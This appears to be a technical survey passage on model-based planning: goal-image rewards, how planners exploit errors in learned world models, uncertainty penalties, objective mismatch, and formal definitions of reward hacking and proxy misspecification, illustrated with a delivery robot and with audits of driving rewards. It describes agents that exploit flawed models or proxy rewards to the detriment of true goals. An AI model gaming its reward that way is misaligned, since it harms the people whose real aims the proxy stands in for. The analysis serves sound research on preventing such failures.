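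The delivery robot's owner can protect the flowers in the same way. Suppose route A crosses two squares of flowers and the owner adds a penalty of 3 for each. Route A's return falls from 4 to −2 while route B's stays at 2, so the robot takes route B around the bed. The robot needs no new training data, provided its state includes the flowers' locations. If the planner used a learned terminal value, that would need retraining.

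An engineer can read a reward function and still not foresee the behavior it will lead to. The hopper's reward was its forward speed, plus 1 for every step, minus a small penalty for large actions. An engineer would have to run the planner to find out that, when it looks 40 steps ahead, the hopper makes a few hops and then struggles to stay upright. The formula also becomes less informative as the task becomes harder to describe with positions and speeds, and for a household robot a complete formula may be too long for anyone to check.

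### A goal image in place of a written reward

Some recent planners avoid writing a formula for each task. The user supplies a picture of the desired outcome, and the planner looks for actions that will make the scene resemble it. An encoder, which is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, processes both the current camera image and the goal image. The world model then predicts how the embedding will change under each candidate action sequence. If $\hat{z}_H$ is the predicted embedding at the end of the plan and $z_g$ is the embedding of the goal image, the plan's score is

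$$-\|\hat{z}_H - z_g\|^2.$$

The reward function can be zero until the last step and then equal minus the squared distance to the goal in embedding space. The planner can evaluate it for any imagined future, so the reward is still known in that sense. However, the reward does not come from the environment, and whether it is correct depends on whether nearby embeddings correspond to outcomes the user would find similarly good.

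The world model needs only images and actions for training. Zhou and colleagues trained a network to predict the embeddings of DINOv2, an existing image encoder. Maes and colleagues trained the encoder and the predictor together, which risks collapse, where the encoder gives every image the same embedding. Prediction then becomes trivially easy, but every plan is at distance zero from the goal, so the planner can't choose between them. To prevent this, Maes and colleagues added a training term that pushes the embeddings to spread out in a Gaussian distribution.

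DINO-WM reached its goal in 98% of trials in a maze, 96% in a room with a wall, 92% with a simulated arm and 90% when pushing a T-shaped block. It succeeded in 82% of trials when walls and doors were in new positions, but in only 34% with object shapes that were not in its training data. LeWorldModel succeeded in 96% of block-pushing trials, against 92% for DINO-WM in the same comparison, and planned up to 48 times faster. In these block-pushing tests, Maes and colleagues took each start and goal from the same recorded trajectory, 25 time steps apart, so the goal was always close and reachable.

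*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a test on physical robots. The researchers trained an encoder on a large collection of internet videos, then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings that had no labels for rewards, tasks or success. They tested the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the recordings, and ran each task ten times in each laboratory. The arm always reached a target position. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and it picked up and placed the cup in 80% and the box in 65%.

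For picking and placing, people supplied three images: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The system switched from one to the next after a fixed number of steps. The planner looked only one step ahead and could not have worked out these stages from the final image, so the people who chose the images did part of the planning. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

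The distance to the goal image can also be a poor guide to progress. RP1, Sommer and Schilling's August 2026 planner, replaces it with a critic, a network trained on recorded trajectories to estimate how many steps remain until the goal. A second network repeatedly revises the whole plan using the critic's estimate and its gradient. RP1 needs 9 model rollouts per decision, compared with 9,000 for the cross-entropy method, the strongest competitor. The speedup is smaller because a graphics processor can run many rollouts at once. RP1 is 13 times faster with one planner and 67 times faster with 50 planners sharing a processor.

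The following success rates, in per cent, all use LeWorldModel as the world model.

| Task | CEM with embedding distance | CEM with critic | RP1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, goal 25 steps away | 84.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Two rooms, goal 100 steps away | 13.3 | 73.0 | 99.3 |
| Arm, loose tolerance | 98.7 | 88.0 | 100.0 |
| Arm, tight tolerance | 80.3 | 63.3 | 95.3 |
| Cube, goal 25 steps away | 74.0 | 80.0 | 92.7 |
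| Cube, goal 100 steps away | 58.0 | 77.7 | 85.3 |

The critic helped most in the two-room task, where the agent often has to move away from the goal to get through a door. On the arm, however, CEM did better with the plain distance than with the critic's learned estimate. The cube scores overstate how well the methods work, because an arm that does nothing succeeds in 56% of the 25-step trials and 45% of the 100-step trials. RP1 also has to be retrained for each world model and goal horizon, so it loses some of the flexibility that made planning attractive.

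### What the distance leaves out

Sommer and Schilling prove that accurate prediction alone does not make distances between embeddings meaningful. For example, a world model that predicts perfectly might embed the current state at (0, 0), one goal at (1, 0) and another at (0, 2), so the first goal is closer. If we multiply the first coordinate of every embedding by 10 and adjust the predictor to match, the new model predicts just as well, but the first goal is now at distance 10 and the second is still at distance 2. Training on prediction alone does not favor either model.

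LeWorldModel's extra training term rules out this stretching because it requires the embeddings to spread equally in all directions. That does not make distance match travel time, as the 13.3% success rate in the two-room task shows. An ordinary distance is also the same in both directions, so it cannot represent that a robot can break a plate in one step but cannot restore it with any sequence of actions.

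The encoder may also discard something the user cares about. Maes and colleagues tested how well other networks could recover physical quantities from the embeddings. In the cube task, these networks recovered the cube's position almost perfectly but its rotation hardly at all. A user who wants the cube to face a certain way can show this in the goal image, but the planner's score will barely depend on the cube's rotation.

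Even with a perfect encoder, the score would not reflect anything the final image does not show. It depends only on the last predicted step, so a gentle route and a rough one that end in the same scene score the same. It cannot express "as fast as possible" or "either of these cups will do", or how much delay is acceptable to avoid a spill. The goal photograph also specifies details that may not matter. If it happens to include a chair by the window, a plan that leaves the chair elsewhere may score lower even if nobody minds where it stands.

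An engineer could handle many of these cases by adding a term to a written reward. Here, though, they cannot simply add a penalty for flowers, because no number in the embedding represents flowers. They would first have to train a detector to recognize flowers from predicted embeddings. Part of the reward would then be learned, like rewards learned from people's judgements, and the planner would search for plans that score well under the detector even when the detector was wrong.

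## When the reward is right but the learned dynamics are wrong

If the dynamics model's predictions are wrong, a correct reward function can still rank a harmful plan first.

Suppose the delivery robot's new destination is three squares ahead, behind a closed glass door, and the way around takes 8 steps. Almost every doorway in the training data was open, so the dynamics model predicts that the robot will roll through this one. The reward is −1 for each step and +10 on arrival, so the direct route has a predicted return of 7 and the detour a return of 2. The robot therefore takes the direct route, hits the glass and stays where it was.

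Replanning does not correct this error. The robot's position has not changed, so the model makes the same prediction and the direct route scores 7 again. The robot drives into the door at every step, and after 20 steps its return is −20. It will continue until someone corrects the model. A few collisions may have little effect on a network trained on thousands of trips through open doorways. If the state does not record whether a door is open, the network cannot learn to tell open doors from closed ones.

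Changing the reward does not help either. The owner could subtract 50 for broken glass, but the planner would apply this penalty only to plans where the model predicts broken glass.

### Penalising uncertain predictions

An ensemble can help if its networks disagree about the door, but averaging their predictions may not be enough. Suppose four of five networks predict that the robot will roll through, and the fifth predicts that it will stand still for an eight-step horizon, with a return of −8. The average for the direct route is (4 × 7 − 8) / 5 = 4, which still beats the detour's 2, so a planner that averages over its networks, like that of Chua and colleagues, would drive into the glass. Averaging does reduce the problem in other cases. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) averages returns over four dynamics predictions and two value estimates, and reports that this makes its planner less able to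 exploit an error in any one of them.

A pessimistic planner goes further and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. MOPO, a 2020 method for learning from a fixed dataset, uses the penalised reward

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) - c\,u(s,a),$$

which *DT²* (2026) implements as a baseline. Here $u$ measures how uncertain the model's prediction is, and $c$ sets the size of the penalty. For a simple illustration, we can penalise whole returns by their standard deviation across the networks. The five predicted returns for the direct route have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 6, so its score is $4 - 6c$. The networks agree about the detour, which keeps its score of 2. Any $c$ above 1/3 therefore sends the robot around.

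MOReL, from the same year, uses a cutoff instead. Where the networks' predictions differ by more than a threshold, its model sends the agent to a bad state it can never leave. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) also recommends a threshold and uses the model only where epistemic uncertainty is low.

Pessimism can lose reward unnecessarily. If the door is in fact open, the cautious robot earns 5 points less than it could have. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) also notes that an ensemble's variance mixes lack of knowledge with real randomness, so penalizing it can discourage an action whose outcomes are random but well understood.

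A more serious weakness is that networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. If all five wrongly predict that a door is open, their standard deviation is zero and so is the penalty. Sharing parts of the network between predictors can make this worse. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examines a model of a four-legged robot whose five predictors do this, and cites earlier work showing that such ensembles understate disagreement. A penalty also does not always improve performance. EfficientTDMPC applies one when it replans from stored experience to produce training targets. On four simulated humanoid tasks, also applying it while the robot was acting brought no further gain.

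### When two models rank policies differently

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) offers a formal definition of model exploitation. Fix the reward function, and let $J_T(\pi)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ under the transition model $T$. The true dynamics $T$ and a learned model $T'$ are exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi).$$

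In the glass-door example, $\pi$ is the detour and $\pi'$ is driving straight ahead. The true return is 2 for the detour and −20 for the direct route, but the learned model predicts 2 for the detour and 7 for the direct route.

The definition depends only on the order of the values. A model that overestimated every policy's return by 100 would be very inaccurate but not exploitable, because it would still rank the policies correctly. But a tiny error can reverse the order of two policies that are almost equally good.

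The paper proves that exploitation is unavoidable on any policy set that contains an open subset, unless the models rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. A policy here is a table of probabilities, one for each action in each state. A set contains an open subset if it includes some policy and every other policy with sufficiently close probabilities. The set of all policies, the set of nearly optimal policies and the set of nearly deterministic policies all meet this condition.

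The proof has three main steps:

1. In a finite environment, a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its probabilities. It therefore varies smoothly, and at each policy it has a gradient, which is the direction of fastest improvement.
2. Suppose that the two models' gradients point in different directions at some policy in the open subset. Then a small change to that policy raises its value under one model and lowers it under the other. A step in this direction and a step in the opposite direction give the two policies that the definition requires.
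3. Otherwise, the gradients point in the same direction throughout the open subset. Because the values are ratios of polynomials, this relationship extends from the subset to the whole space of policies. The two models then rank every policy in the same order, which is the first exception.

The theorem guarantees that a reversal exists, but not that it is large or that a planner will choose either of the two policies. It also does not apply to finite sets of policies, such as the fixed number of action sequences that a random-shooting planner compares. The paper leaves open which conditions would make an imperfect model safe in that case.

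Skalse and colleagues' 2022 definition of reward hacking has the same form, but compares two reward functions instead of two transition models. Any case of exploitation can be turned into a case of hacking by keeping the true dynamics and defining a second reward function, which gives each state and action a reward proportional to how much more often $\pi'$ visits it than $\pi$ does. This reward function favours $\pi'$, just as the flawed model did, so for this pair of policies, planning with the wrong model has the same effect as planning with a wrong reward.

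However, changing the reward function can reverse a preference between policies that no error in the dynamics could reverse. Suppose one reward function rewards pressing a left button and another rewards pressing a right button. Always pressing left is better under the first, and always pressing right is better under the second. No error in the dynamics could reverse either preference, because the reward for a press is the same in every state.

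### How far ahead is safe

Small reversals in ranking may not matter in practice. The paper therefore calls two models $\varepsilon$-exploitable only if they rank some pair of policies in opposite order and the margin exceeds $\varepsilon$ in both models. Whether this can happen depends on the model's error and on the weight given to later rewards.

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let $\delta$ be the largest total variation distance between the two models' predictions for any state and action. This is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one prediction into the other. A reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ is impossible if the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most

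$$H_{\text{safe}}(\varepsilon, \delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

The effective horizon describes how quickly discounting shrinks later rewards. It is different from the planning horizon $H$.

To derive the formula, write $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$. Lobel and Parr showed in 2024 that a policy's values under the two models differ by at most

$$B = h - \frac{h}{1 + (h-1)\delta}.$$

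If there is a reversal larger than $\varepsilon$, adding its two inequalities gives

$$\big[J_T(\pi) - J_{T'}(\pi)\big] + \big[J_{T'}(\pi') - J_T(\pi')\big] > 2\varepsilon.$$

Neither bracket can be larger than $B$, so such a reversal can occur only when $B > \varepsilon$. Solving $B = \varepsilon$ for $h$ gives the safe horizon.

With a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 1$ and a model error of $\delta = 0.01$, the safe horizon is $(2 + \sqrt{400})/2 = 11$, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91. With an error of 0.0001, it is $(2 + \sqrt{40{,}000})/2 = 101$, or a discount factor of about 0.99. The model has to be 100 times as accurate for the agent to look about 10 times as far ahead. A simpler but slightly too cautious rule is to keep the effective horizon below $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$, which gives 10 and 100.

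No better general bound is possible. Suppose that an agent earns 1 per step until it falls into a pit, and nothing afterwards. One action is safe and the other carries a 1% risk of falling, but the model swaps the two. At an effective horizon of 11, always choosing the safe action is worth 11 and always choosing the risky one is worth 10. The model reverses these values, so the true and predicted margins are both exactly 1. At any longer horizon, the margins would exceed the tolerance.

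The formula is hard to apply to a real robot. It assumes finitely many states and actions, whereas positions and velocities are continuous. It also depends on the single worst prediction. The delivery robot's model assigns probability 1 to the robot passing through a door that is certain to stop it, so $\delta = 1$ and the safe horizon is only $1 + \varepsilon$, however accurate the model is everywhere else. If the environment and the model are both deterministic, $\delta$ is either 0 or 1, and one mistake anywhere reduces the guarantee to this minimum. The formula's tolerance also scales with the range of the rewards. The delivery robot's rewards span 10 points, so a tolerance of 1 allows reversals of 10 points.

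Shortening the horizon can still help. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on the task of swinging up a simulated two-link pendulum, and suggests that the short planning horizon and replanning at every step probably helped. But *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) found that planning fails when the target lies beyond the last imagined step, even if every prediction is perfect. A delivery robot that looked only two steps ahead would no longer favour the glass door, but it wouldn't favour the detour either.

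### Harder search and larger errors

A planner that compares many plans tends to choose one whose score is too high. Suppose that $N$ plans are equally good in reality, and that the model adds an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each score. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Search or Scoring?* that the best-scored plan then looks better than it is by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$, which is about $3.0\sigma$ for 100 plans and $4.3\sigma$ for 10,000. Decision theorists call this effect the optimizer's curse. If good and bad plans differ by much more than $\sigma$, the effect does little harm and a larger search is useful. If they differ by less, a larger search mainly finds plans with larger errors. The formula assumes a fixed set of plans, but the cross-entropy method keeps drawing new samples near plans that already score well, and those scores may be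 high because of an error.

Jia and colleagues tested whether failures came from the search or the scoring in planners that score plans by the distance to a goal image. They chose tasks with a known solution and computed the planner's score for it. If the solution scored better than every plan the search had recorded, they attributed the failure to the search. Otherwise, they attributed it to the scoring. With the world model DINO-WM, the search caused 29 of 34 failures on the block-pushing task Push-T. On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the scoring caused all 67 failures.

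On Metaworld, Jia and colleagues found that the distance to the goal ranked a random success above a random failure 94% of the time when they applied it to images of what the arm had actually done. When they applied it to the model's predictions for the same plans, this fell to 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The reward function was therefore good, but wrong predictions made it almost useless to the planner.

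They then gave the search four times as many samples. On Push-T, successes rose from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld, the predicted scores improved on 108 of 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43. With a second world model, JEPA-WM, successes rose from 68 to 70 on Push-T and from 27 to 34 on Metaworld, though the Metaworld gain could easily be due to chance. To test whether the type of failure depended on the task or on the model, they kept Push-T and reduced the numerical precision of DINO-WM's predictor. Scoring was at fault in 22% of failures at full precision, 80% at 6 bits and all of them at 3 bits.

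Planners that improve a plan by following gradients have a similar problem. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tracked one such planner in a maze with a simulated four-legged robot. The actual error at the end of the plan fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 optimisation steps, then barely changed (22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90). Meanwhile, the gap between the actual and predicted error nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. The model ranked recorded action sequences moderately well, but it ranked heavily optimised plans no better than chance.

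Extra planning can turn a success into a failure. In *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models*, Chen (2026) tested a small network that revises plans for Push-T in 16 cases, using eight scenes with each of two world models. In each case, he replayed the same ten commands, then allowed 4, 8 or 12 revisions at the next planning event and 8 at every later one. The planner succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 cases respectively, and the extra revisions did not turn any failure into a success.

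Both losses occurred in the same scene. With the first world model, four revisions gave a plan with a predicted squared distance of 19.7 from the goal, and the task succeeded. Eight or twelve revisions reduced the prediction to 10.3, and the task failed. With the second model, twelve revisions reduced the prediction from 21.7 to 7.5, and the task failed again. One scene out of eight is weak evidence about how often this happens. Chen also could not determine whether the dynamics model caused the failures, since the distance measure or the planner's later decisions could have caused them instead.

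In other experiments, more search and replanning greatly improved success, even with imperfect scores. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, increased the search from 5 rounds of 64 samples to 30 rounds of 300. With JEPA-WM, this raised success on Push-T from 12.5% to 67.4% without replanning. In a maze task, replanning raised success from 77.1% to 91.0%. The score still ranked plans unreliably. After the larger search in the maze, the top-scored plan succeeded in 75.7% of trials and a random plan from the final round in 76.9%. By then the search had found a group of similar plans, most of which worked, so choosing among them by score made little difference.

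The model is not always the main limitation. *IMWM* (2026) replaced a learned predictor with the true dynamics and kept the same search budget. Performance barely improved, and the remaining failures came from the search. Extra search can also make no difference to the outcome. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026) cut one planner's budget on Push-T from 9,000 to 2,400 sequences, and the planner's success rate stayed at 96%. Searching harder is therefore riskiest when the model's errors are large for the plans being compared. Bakshi and Bose report a similar decline in true return when the planner searches against a learned reward.

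### Staying close to familiar actions

If a model is most accurate near its training data, the planner can search for plans close to that data. In CriticJEPA, a second network trained on recorded trajectories proposes plans, and the world model is used only to choose among them. Picking the best of 100 proposals gave an actual error of 20.2, lower than at any tested stage of the gradient search. Another variant improves each proposal with a few gradient steps and penalises it for moving far from its starting point.

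Jia and colleagues got better results on some tasks without using the model. For each of 168 new Metaworld tasks, they retrieved 30 short action sequences from demonstrations with similar starting and final positions. Using the average of these sequences solved 127 tasks, while using DINO-WM to choose one of the 30 solved 84 and using JEPA-WM solved 87. But averaging worked badly on Push-T, where the path has to be precise, and it solved only 3 of 64 tasks in which the agent had to pass through a door.

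In *Back on Track*, Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a planner to help an existing robot policy when it stopped making progress. The planner sampled actions close to the one the policy proposed, varying them in ways that were common in the recorded data. Over 3,000 simulated trials, this raised the success rate from 72.6% to 81.5%. The planner prevented failure in 369 trials but caused it in 102 that would have succeeded.

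The method reduced model exploitation but did not eliminate it. When the robot had to put a thin wine bottle on top of a cabinet, the world model predicted grasps that did not happen, and the robot sometimes tipped the bottle over. Success on this task fell by one percentage point. The dynamics did not cause every spoiled trial, because the planner also used a learned estimate of progress to decide when to step in and which plan to choose. Staying near familiar actions also limits what the planner can discover, since a good plan may be unlike anything in the data.

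### Rewards for states that cannot occur

A flawed model can also predict states that are impossible in the real environment. Even a reward function that is correct for every real state has no correct value for these states. For example, a reward for forward speed gives a very high score to a predicted speed that no real robot could reach.

*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) demonstrates the problem with a simple video game in which a spaceship fires at three targets. The player loses 1 point for each shot, and gains 20 for hitting a target in the centre or 10 for hitting it elsewhere. The dynamics model predicts each pixel from a small patch of the previous image. When a bullet is just below a target, the patches for some of the pixels it will affect are too small to include it, so the model draws a misshapen explosion.

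The correct reward function detects a hit by checking for the exact shape of an explosion. This always gives the right score in the real game, but the learned model predicts a misshapen explosion, so the function returns 0 for the hit. The planner therefore counts the penalty for each shot but not the reward for hitting, and it plays very badly.

Talvitie's solution was to train a reward function on the model's own states. The algorithm runs the same actions in the real game and in the model, and pairs each state $z_t$ from the model with the reward that the real game gave at that step. The reward function thus learns that a misshapen explosion is worth 20. If the game is deterministic and the actions do not depend on the predicted states, the average error in the planner's estimate of the return is at most

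$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\, \mathbb{E}\,\big|R(s_t,a_t) - \hat{R}(z_t,a_t)\big|,$$

where $s_t$ is the real state and $\hat{R}$ the learned reward function. This sum can be zero even if every predicted state is wrong, as long as the rewards match.

Talvitie compared the correct reward function with two learned ones, one trained on real states and the other on states generated by the model. When the model's patches were too small, planning with the correct function failed. The function trained on real states did somewhat better, because it happened to generalise to some distorted images. The one trained on the model's states performed almost as well as a planner with a perfect model, provided the dynamics model had also learned to correct its own earlier errors.

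This remedy gives up part of the advantage of a known reward function. An engineer can still use the correct function to label real states, but the planner needs a separate function tailored to the errors of one model. Each change to the model or the goal may require retraining that separate function.

### When a more accurate model plans worse

Improving the model's predictions may not prevent these failures, because the model is usually trained to predict the next state accurately, whereas the planner uses it to distinguish good plans from bad ones. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, call this difference objective mismatch.

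In one study, researchers trained 1,000 models for balancing a pole on a cart and 2,400 for the half-cheetah, and planned with each one. They then compared the reward the planner earned with the likelihood the model assigned to recorded transitions, a standard measure of accuracy. If accuracy guaranteed good planning, the correlation would be close to 1.

| Recorded transitions | Pole on a cart | Half-cheetah |
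|---|---|---|
| From expert behaviour | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| From the planner's own training | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| From the whole state space | −0.06 | 0.19 |

The correlations were weak in most cases, and for the pole task the correlation disappeared when the test covered the whole state space. A model can score well on such a test by being accurate in many states that are irrelevant to the task.

Lambert and colleagues also deliberately constructed an accurate model that led to poor planning. They started with a model that earned the planner a reward of 176 on the pole task and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. They searched for parameters that lowered the planner's reward, penalising any loss of likelihood. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood improved slightly. Likelihood is the usual measure for comparing models, and here it would have favoured the one that was worse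 for planning.

*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) reports a reproduction of LeWorldModel's two-room task in which the planner reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of those 100 steps away. Among three versions of the model, the more accurate ones were better at reaching nearby goals, but the least accurate was best at reaching distant ones. The paper concludes that the planner's objective caused the poor long-range results and that the model needed no improvement.

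As a partial remedy for objective mismatch, Lambert and colleagues weighted transitions near the best trajectory more heavily in training. The planner then learned the pole task from less data, but its results varied more with larger datasets. Performance also dropped when the training data lay too close to that trajectory, because the planner sometimes strayed from it and the model could not predict what would happen next. The method requires knowing the best trajectory in advance, which is usually what the planner is supposed to find. It also fits the model to one task, so an engineer who changes the reward function may have to retrain the dynamics model.

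## When the dynamics are right but the written reward is wrong

The delivery robot can still ruin the flower bed when its dynamics model is perfect. Suppose the damage to the flowers is as bad for the robot's owner as losing 5 points, so route A is worth 4 − 5 = −1 and route B is still worth 2. The model predicts the damage exactly, but the written reward has no term for flowers, so the planner scores route A at 4 and takes it. More data would not help, because the predictions are already correct. The safe horizon does not help either, because it only limits the harm from errors in the dynamics and is infinite when there are none.

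### Omissions, weights and stand-ins

The owner could include the flowers in the reward and still get the trade-off wrong. With a total penalty of 1 for crossing the bed, route A scores 3, which is still higher than route B's score. Any penalty above 2 makes route B score higher, so the owner does not need an exact penalty to get the right choice between these two routes.

The owner might instead penalise soil on the wheels, because a robot that has crossed the bed usually comes back dirty. The robot can then cross without penalty whenever the ground is dry. An accurate model makes this worse, since the planner can predict when the soil will not stick.

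*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan et al., 2022) sorts such mistakes into three groups. Misweighting means the reward includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative importance. Ontological misspecification means it uses the wrong measurements to capture a concept, as when it measures soil instead of damage. Scope misspecification means it measures over too narrow a range, as when a camera counts crushed flowers in only half the bed.

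*Expectation Alignment* (2024) attributes such rewards to people's false beliefs about the agent and their limited ability to work out what behaviour a reward will produce. The owner may have left the flowers out of the reward because they thought the robot could not climb the kerb around the bed. The reward would then have been adequate for the robot they had in mind. Inverse reward design allows for this by treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants.

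### When two reward functions disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They compare the true reward with a proxy, the reward that the agent optimises in its place. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ under the true reward and $J_2(\pi)$ its value under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

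$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

For the delivery robot, $\pi$ is route A, with a true value of −1 and a proxy value of 4, and $\pi'$ is route B, with a value of 2 under both rewards. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and a change of policy that raises the proxy return never lowers the true return.

A proxy can leave something out without being hackable. In an example from the paper, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and cleaning each room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom never reverses the owner's ranking of two sets of rooms, but one that rewards only the attic ranks cleaning it above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which the owner would value twice as much. According to Skalse and colleagues, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2020 that optimising a proxy with missing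 features can drive the true reward arbitrarily low, if each feature has diminishing returns and improving one means giving up more and more of the others.

The proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe only if the robot cannot choose at random. A policy that cleans just the attic is worth 1 under both rewards. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability 0.9 is worth 0.9 under the proxy and 1.9 under the true reward. The two rewards therefore rank these policies in opposite orders.

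Skalse and colleagues proved that, on any set of policies that contains an open subset, two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all the policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. The same condition on the set of policies makes model exploitation unavoidable.

The proof is simpler than the one for dynamics models, because each policy has the same visit counts under both rewards. A policy's value is $J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a)$, where $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. This value is linear in the counts, and small changes to the policy can shift the counts in every direction the environment allows. Unless both values increase fastest in the same direction, some shift raises one value and lowers the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* later derived both this theorem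 and its own result on wrong dynamics from a more general theorem about when two ways of valuing policies must disagree.

For a finite set of policies, however, such as the action sequences that a random-shooting planner compares, a second theorem guarantees that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that neither ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does nor rates them all equally. The original theorem required only that at least two policies have different visit counts. But if the set contains exactly two policies, a proxy can only agree with the true reward, reverse it or produce a tie, so the promised proxy does not exist. The same problem arises whenever the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single straight line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrected the theorem in 2026 by excluding that case.

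An engineer cannot easily use this guarantee. The proof starts with the true reward and changes it gradually until two policies tie, so constructing the proxy this way requires the true reward.

The theorems also do not show whether a particular written reward will cause harm. Suppose the owner underestimates the damage and writes a penalty of 3. Route A now scores 1, route B scores 2, and a slow version of route B with two wasted steps scores 0. The written reward ranks route A above the slow version of route B, but their true values are −1 and 0, so the pair of rewards is hackable. The planner still takes route B at normal speed, which is the best plan under both rewards. A hackable pair does harm only if optimisation leads to a policy that is worse under the true reward.

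Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking also counts policies with a low proxy return and a high true return, which an optimiser is unlikely to find. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They acknowledge that the definition may be too strict and suggest counting only reversals above a certain size. They still conclude that designers must prevent hacking by restricting the available policies, limiting the optimisation, or using methods that do not optimise a reward.

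### Proxies that fail under optimisation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, set a less demanding standard. They start from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and a proxy whose rewards correlate with the true rewards for the states and actions that this policy visits. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy under the proxy, the proxy is hackable when

$$J_1(\pi^*) < J_1(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

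In other words, optimising the proxy leaves people worse off than keeping the reference policy.

Suppose the delivery robot has always used route B. On those trips the written reward equals the true reward at every step, so the two are perfectly correlated, and an engineer who checked the written reward against old trips would find nothing wrong. Once a planner optimises the written reward and finds route A, the correlation breaks down and the true return falls from 2 to −1.

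Under this definition, the penalty of 3 is acceptable because the planner still chooses route B. However, the result depends on the reference policy. If that policy had the robot wander through the flowers and earn −3, switching to route A would count as an improvement. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the definition to prove that rewards corrected by its method are not hackable.

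### Checking published driving rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues examined hand-written rewards from 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They studied ten of these closely and could estimate the return of a whole drive for nine of them.

They first compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return. For a finer test, they calculated how often a car could crash before driving became no better than staying parked. This is the point at which

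$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrival}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash}),$$

where $G$ is the return of a drive and $p$ is the probability of arriving safely.

For example, suppose a car earns 10 points per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip and loses 100 points in a crash. Arriving is worth 100, crashing halfway is worth 50 − 100 = −50, and staying parked is worth 0. The equation gives $p = 1/3$, or one completed trip for every two crashes. Those three trips cover 20 kilometres, so under this reward a car that crashes every 10 kilometres scores the same as one that stays parked. To demand 100,000 kilometres between crashes, the designer would have to raise the penalty from 100 to 1,000,000.

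Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as the team's rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still be acceptable. One of the nine came from work on a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.

Thirteen of the 19 publications also rewarded ways of driving instead of outcomes, for instance by penalising lane changes. Such a penalty discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues distinguish this from a trade-off between outcomes that people care about. Saving fuel can conflict with avoiding a collision, but if both have the right weights, the best compromise is still the best drive overall.

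A possible defence of mild crash penalties is that an untrained agent facing a harsh one may learn never to move. The team suggests starting training with a small penalty and raising it as the driving improves. An MPC planner has less need for a mild penalty because it does not learn to drive from its rewards. With an accurate model and a thorough search, it can find a safe route even when the penalty is very large.

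The 19 publications are about training policies, but the same checks apply to cost functions for planning and control. A later survey, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), concludes that researchers still pay too little attention to reward design, and extends this criticism to the objective functions in modular driving systems.

### Stronger optimisation and a cartwheeling planner

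A flawed reward may work well until the agent becomes better at optimising it. Pan and colleagues trained agents on nine misspecified rewards in four environments and measured their performance under the true reward. According to Skalse and colleagues, five of the nine led to reward hacking. In some cases, a small increase in the agent's capacity produced a sudden change in behaviour and a sharp drop in the true reward. This was early evidence that testing a reward with a weak agent may not reveal what a stronger one will do.

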